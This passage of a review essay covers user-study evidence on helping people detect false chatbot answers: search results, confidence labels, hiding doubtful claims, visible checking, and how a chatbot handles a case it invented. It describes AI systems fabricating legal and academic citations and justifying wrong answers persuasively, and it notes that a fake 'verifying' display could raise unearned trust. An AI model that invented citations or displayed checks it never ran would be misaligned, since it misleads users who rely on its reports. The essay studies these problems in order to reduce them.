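| Overall opinion of the system | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of true answers and small falsehoods. The gap was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 when results were supplied, and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Ratings of true answers rose only when people did their own searches. The supplied results were as relevant as the ones people found and as likely to contain a correct answer, so their quality doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people are suspicious when a system presents evidence that it is right.

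People's opinion of the system fell in both search groups, which the researchers call a dilemma for developers. But the system deserved a lower rating because six of its nine answers were false, and even 3.3 out of 5 seems generous. A company that chose its design by user ratings would have left out the search results, even though they helped people judge the answers.

Conditions were favorable because about 91% of the sets of search results contained at least one correct answer. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, where sources conflicted, people who opened more web pages did no better. A legal citation should be easier to check than most claims, because a good court database either contains the case or doesn't. However, people in the third group had to search, so the experiment doesn't show how many would choose to.

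People may also need less than a full document to check an AI's answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Some participants got the whole article, some got the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and some got an explanation written by a language model.

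People given the three paragraphs worked faster than those given the whole article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes explained why a false answer was incorrect. The lawyer might likewise become more confident in a case that doesn't exist if the chatbot explained why *Harlow* supports her argument.

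An explanation can present more than one side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them to solve. The AI answered half the problems incorrectly. Each of the five groups had 25 people. These percentages are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

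| What people saw with the answer | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This seems too strong, because people who read the model's reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%). They accepted many more true answers and only slightly more false ones. Still, an invented case can harm the lawyer far more than a missed real one, so she would do better with arguments on both sides. The evidence that such arguments reduce acceptance of false answers is weak, though, because each group made only about 100 judgments of false answers and a drop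 of six percentage points could easily be chance.

### Confidence labels and source icons

A confidence label takes less time to read than search results. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of label on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer appeared alone or with one of five indicators: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence score of 85% or 30%, source icons, or source icons with a sentence on how certain the answer was.

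Before learning whether an answer was right, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. One of the incorrect answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, although the soil should dry out between waterings. The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions, but these differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

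The confidence indicators did little before people knew that an answer was wrong, which is when they needed help. That is more worrying than the disappearance of the indicators' effect afterwards, because a confidence label has little to add once someone knows about the error.

Warren and colleagues put high- and low-confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike, so the benefit of accurate labels can only be estimated indirectly from their experiment. On average, people rated answers marked high confidence 0.15 points more accurate than those marked low confidence, and this effect didn't differ reliably between right and wrong answers. Labels that are correct for a share q of answers should therefore widen the gap between ratings of true and false answers by about 0.15 × (2q − 1) points. Perfect labels would add 0.15 points, roughly doubling the gap. Labels that were right three-quarters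 of the time would add less than 0.08 points, and labels that were right half the time would add nothing.

These participants didn't have to act on the answers, and people who do might pay more attention to labels. But they would also need to know what the labels mean. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One said she would take high confidence to mean that "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. A high-confidence label on *Harlow* could discourage the lawyer from looking it up.

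A chatbot can also express doubt within the answer itself. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall, although participants still accepted some wrong answers.

Such a phrase may also encourage people to check answers. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which people opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure", compared with 30% of the others. The pilot had only six participants, and some of its figures are odd. They imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted almost every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one. It is hard to see how people could have told these sources apart without opening them.

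A tool can encourage people to check its output without reducing their trust in it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* that verification indicators in a tool for writing climate stories led people to view more sources and trust the tool more.

### Is it honest to hide doubtful claims?

Software that can detect doubtful claims could remove them instead of labeling them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this on 148 of their colleagues at IBM. Participants imagined they were journalists and read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the factual claims were wrong. They then judged whether statements about each person were correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

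| Treatment of doubtful claims | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Left as they were, with sound claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Replaced with "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred doubtful claims. They judged more statements correctly than people who saw the doubtful claims highlighted, but neither method was reliably better than leaving the text unchanged. Hiding a false claim also makes the task easier, since people are less likely to accept a statement they haven't read in the biography.

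The higher trust was partly deserved, because the edited biographies were more accurate. But the researchers used human judgments to identify every false claim, and real software would make mistakes. Suppose a biography has 19 true claims and 15 false ones, and the software removes 12 of the false claims and two of the true ones. Only three of the remaining 20 claims would be false, a great improvement, but nothing would mark those three as doubtful. A reader who knew about the filter might assume that everything left had passed a check.

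Removing a claim seems honest if the reader can see that something is missing, as with "[..]". Do and Geyer also suggest letting people hover over the gap to reveal the hidden text. Making a claim vague is honest if the vague version is true and still useful. "He moved abroad in the 1950s" may be both, even if the city and year in the original claim were wrong.

Blurring *Harlow* to "A court has ruled on luggage lost on a connecting flight" would still imply that the case exists, and the lawyer would no longer have a name to look up. The chatbot should remove the citation and tell her that it couldn't find a case. Do and Geyer also warn against applying their results to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight, and a court filing surely involves such decisions.

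### Visible checking

A chatbot could also check its answers while the user watches. *업무 환경에서 AI 어시스턴트의 할루시네이션을 경험하는 사용자와의 관계를 형성하는 HCI 요소* (박, 2024), a Korean study of AI assistants at work, tested this on people whose jobs involve research. They trusted the assistant more when they could see it checking that its information was accurate. Displays of sincerity had little effect on trust.

This is encouraging because checking, unlike sincerity, can make an answer more reliable. But the study measured trust and people's sense of partnership with the assistant, so it doesn't show whether they caught more false answers. A progress bar labeled "Verifying sources" might raise trust even if the software verified nothing.

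A model that rereads its own answer may confirm *Harlow* for the same reasons it generated the case. Searching a court database is a better check because it doesn't use the model to decide whether the case exists. The interface should therefore state what the software checked and what it found, such as "Searched the court database: no match", and never display a general "verified" badge.

### What to say about an invented citation

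A tool shouldn't leave a lawyer to judge a citation by its appearance. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and describes how a plausible title, a working link and familiar authors can get an invented reference past a quick inspection. A link may even be a sign that a citation is fake. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study of older ChatGPT models in which 18% of fabricated citations had links, compared with 5% of real ones.

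Designers also cannot assume that people will check what a tool tells them. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 94 researchers about citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% said they copied citation entries without checking them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers.

The software should therefore look up every case before displaying it. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), participants were reluctant to leave verification entirely to AI, and suggested dividing the work by type of task or importance of citation. The software could confirm that each case exists, and the lawyer could read the rulings herself, starting with those her argument depends on. If the database had no match for *Harlow*, the chatbot would leave it out and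 write "I couldn't find a case on this."

Suppose, though, that the chatbot can't search a court database and has already given her *Harlow* along with two other cases. Before she notices anything wrong, the answer should include a message like this:

> "I'm not sure that *Harlow v. Coastal Airways* is a real case. I haven't looked it up. Please search for it before you cite it."

A button beside the message would open a legal database with the case name already typed in. The chatbot should say "I'm not sure" only when it has some sign that a citation is doubtful, because if it says so about every case, she can't tell which ones to doubt. It should say "I haven't looked it up" beside all three cases, since that is true of each.

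Once she reports that *Harlow* doesn't exist, the chatbot could reply:

> "I'm sorry. I made that case up. I haven't looked up the other two cases either, so please check them before you use them. I don't have a replacement for *Harlow*."

Experiments support some parts of these messages better than others.

| Part of the design | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | Moderate. Similar phrases reduced agreement and improved accuracy on medical questions. |
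| "I haven't looked it up" | No direct test. |
| Button that opens a search | Good for searches people have to run, but weaker for optional ones. Nahar and colleagues required the search. |
| "I'm sorry" | Weak. People had no clear preference among three apologies for an invented citation. |
| "I made that case up" | Mixed. Experiments disagree on whether self-blame restores more trust than blaming something else. |
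| Warning about the other two cases | No direct test. |
| No replacement case | No direct test. |

There are good reasons for the untested parts. The chatbot produced all three citations in the same way, so an error in one is a reason to doubt the others. A replacement for *Harlow* would be just as doubtful unless the chatbot could look it up. Both messages also leave out praise, sympathy and small talk, because warm or chatty wording has made people more willing to believe false answers.

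### When should trust recover?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reply that scored highest for restoring trust was sympathetic and blamed the user. A company might prefer a reply like this, but it gave people no reason to think the next piece of advice would be better.

To see how restored trust could harm the lawyer, suppose she starts out 80% sure that the chatbot is a careful model that invents 2% of its citations. She gives a 20% chance to its being a careless one that invents 30%. Her estimate that any given citation is false is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 7.6%. After she discovers that *Harlow* is invented, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is careless:

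(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.79

Her estimate for the next citation should therefore rise to about 0.79 × 0.30 + 0.21 × 0.02, or 24%. An apology doesn't change this figure if the chatbot would produce it whether it was careful or careless.

If the apology nevertheless restores her trust completely, she will go back to acting as though the risk were 7.6%. Suppose that checking a citation takes five minutes. At a risk of 7.6%, checking saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than about 66 minutes. At 24%, it saves time if an error would waste more than about 21 minutes. So if an error would waste between about 21 and 66 minutes, the apology would lead her to skip a check that she should make.

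Trust should recover when the chatbot becomes more reliable or she gets better evidence about its answers. For example, the company might connect it to a court database and have it withhold any case it can't find there. If this caught 90% of invented citations and never removed a real one, the risk that a remaining case was invented would fall from 24% to about 3%, lower than her estimate before the error. The chatbot could then tell her, "I found both of the other cases in the court database." It should also show her the relevant passage from each ruling, because a real case may not support the point the chatbot cited it for.
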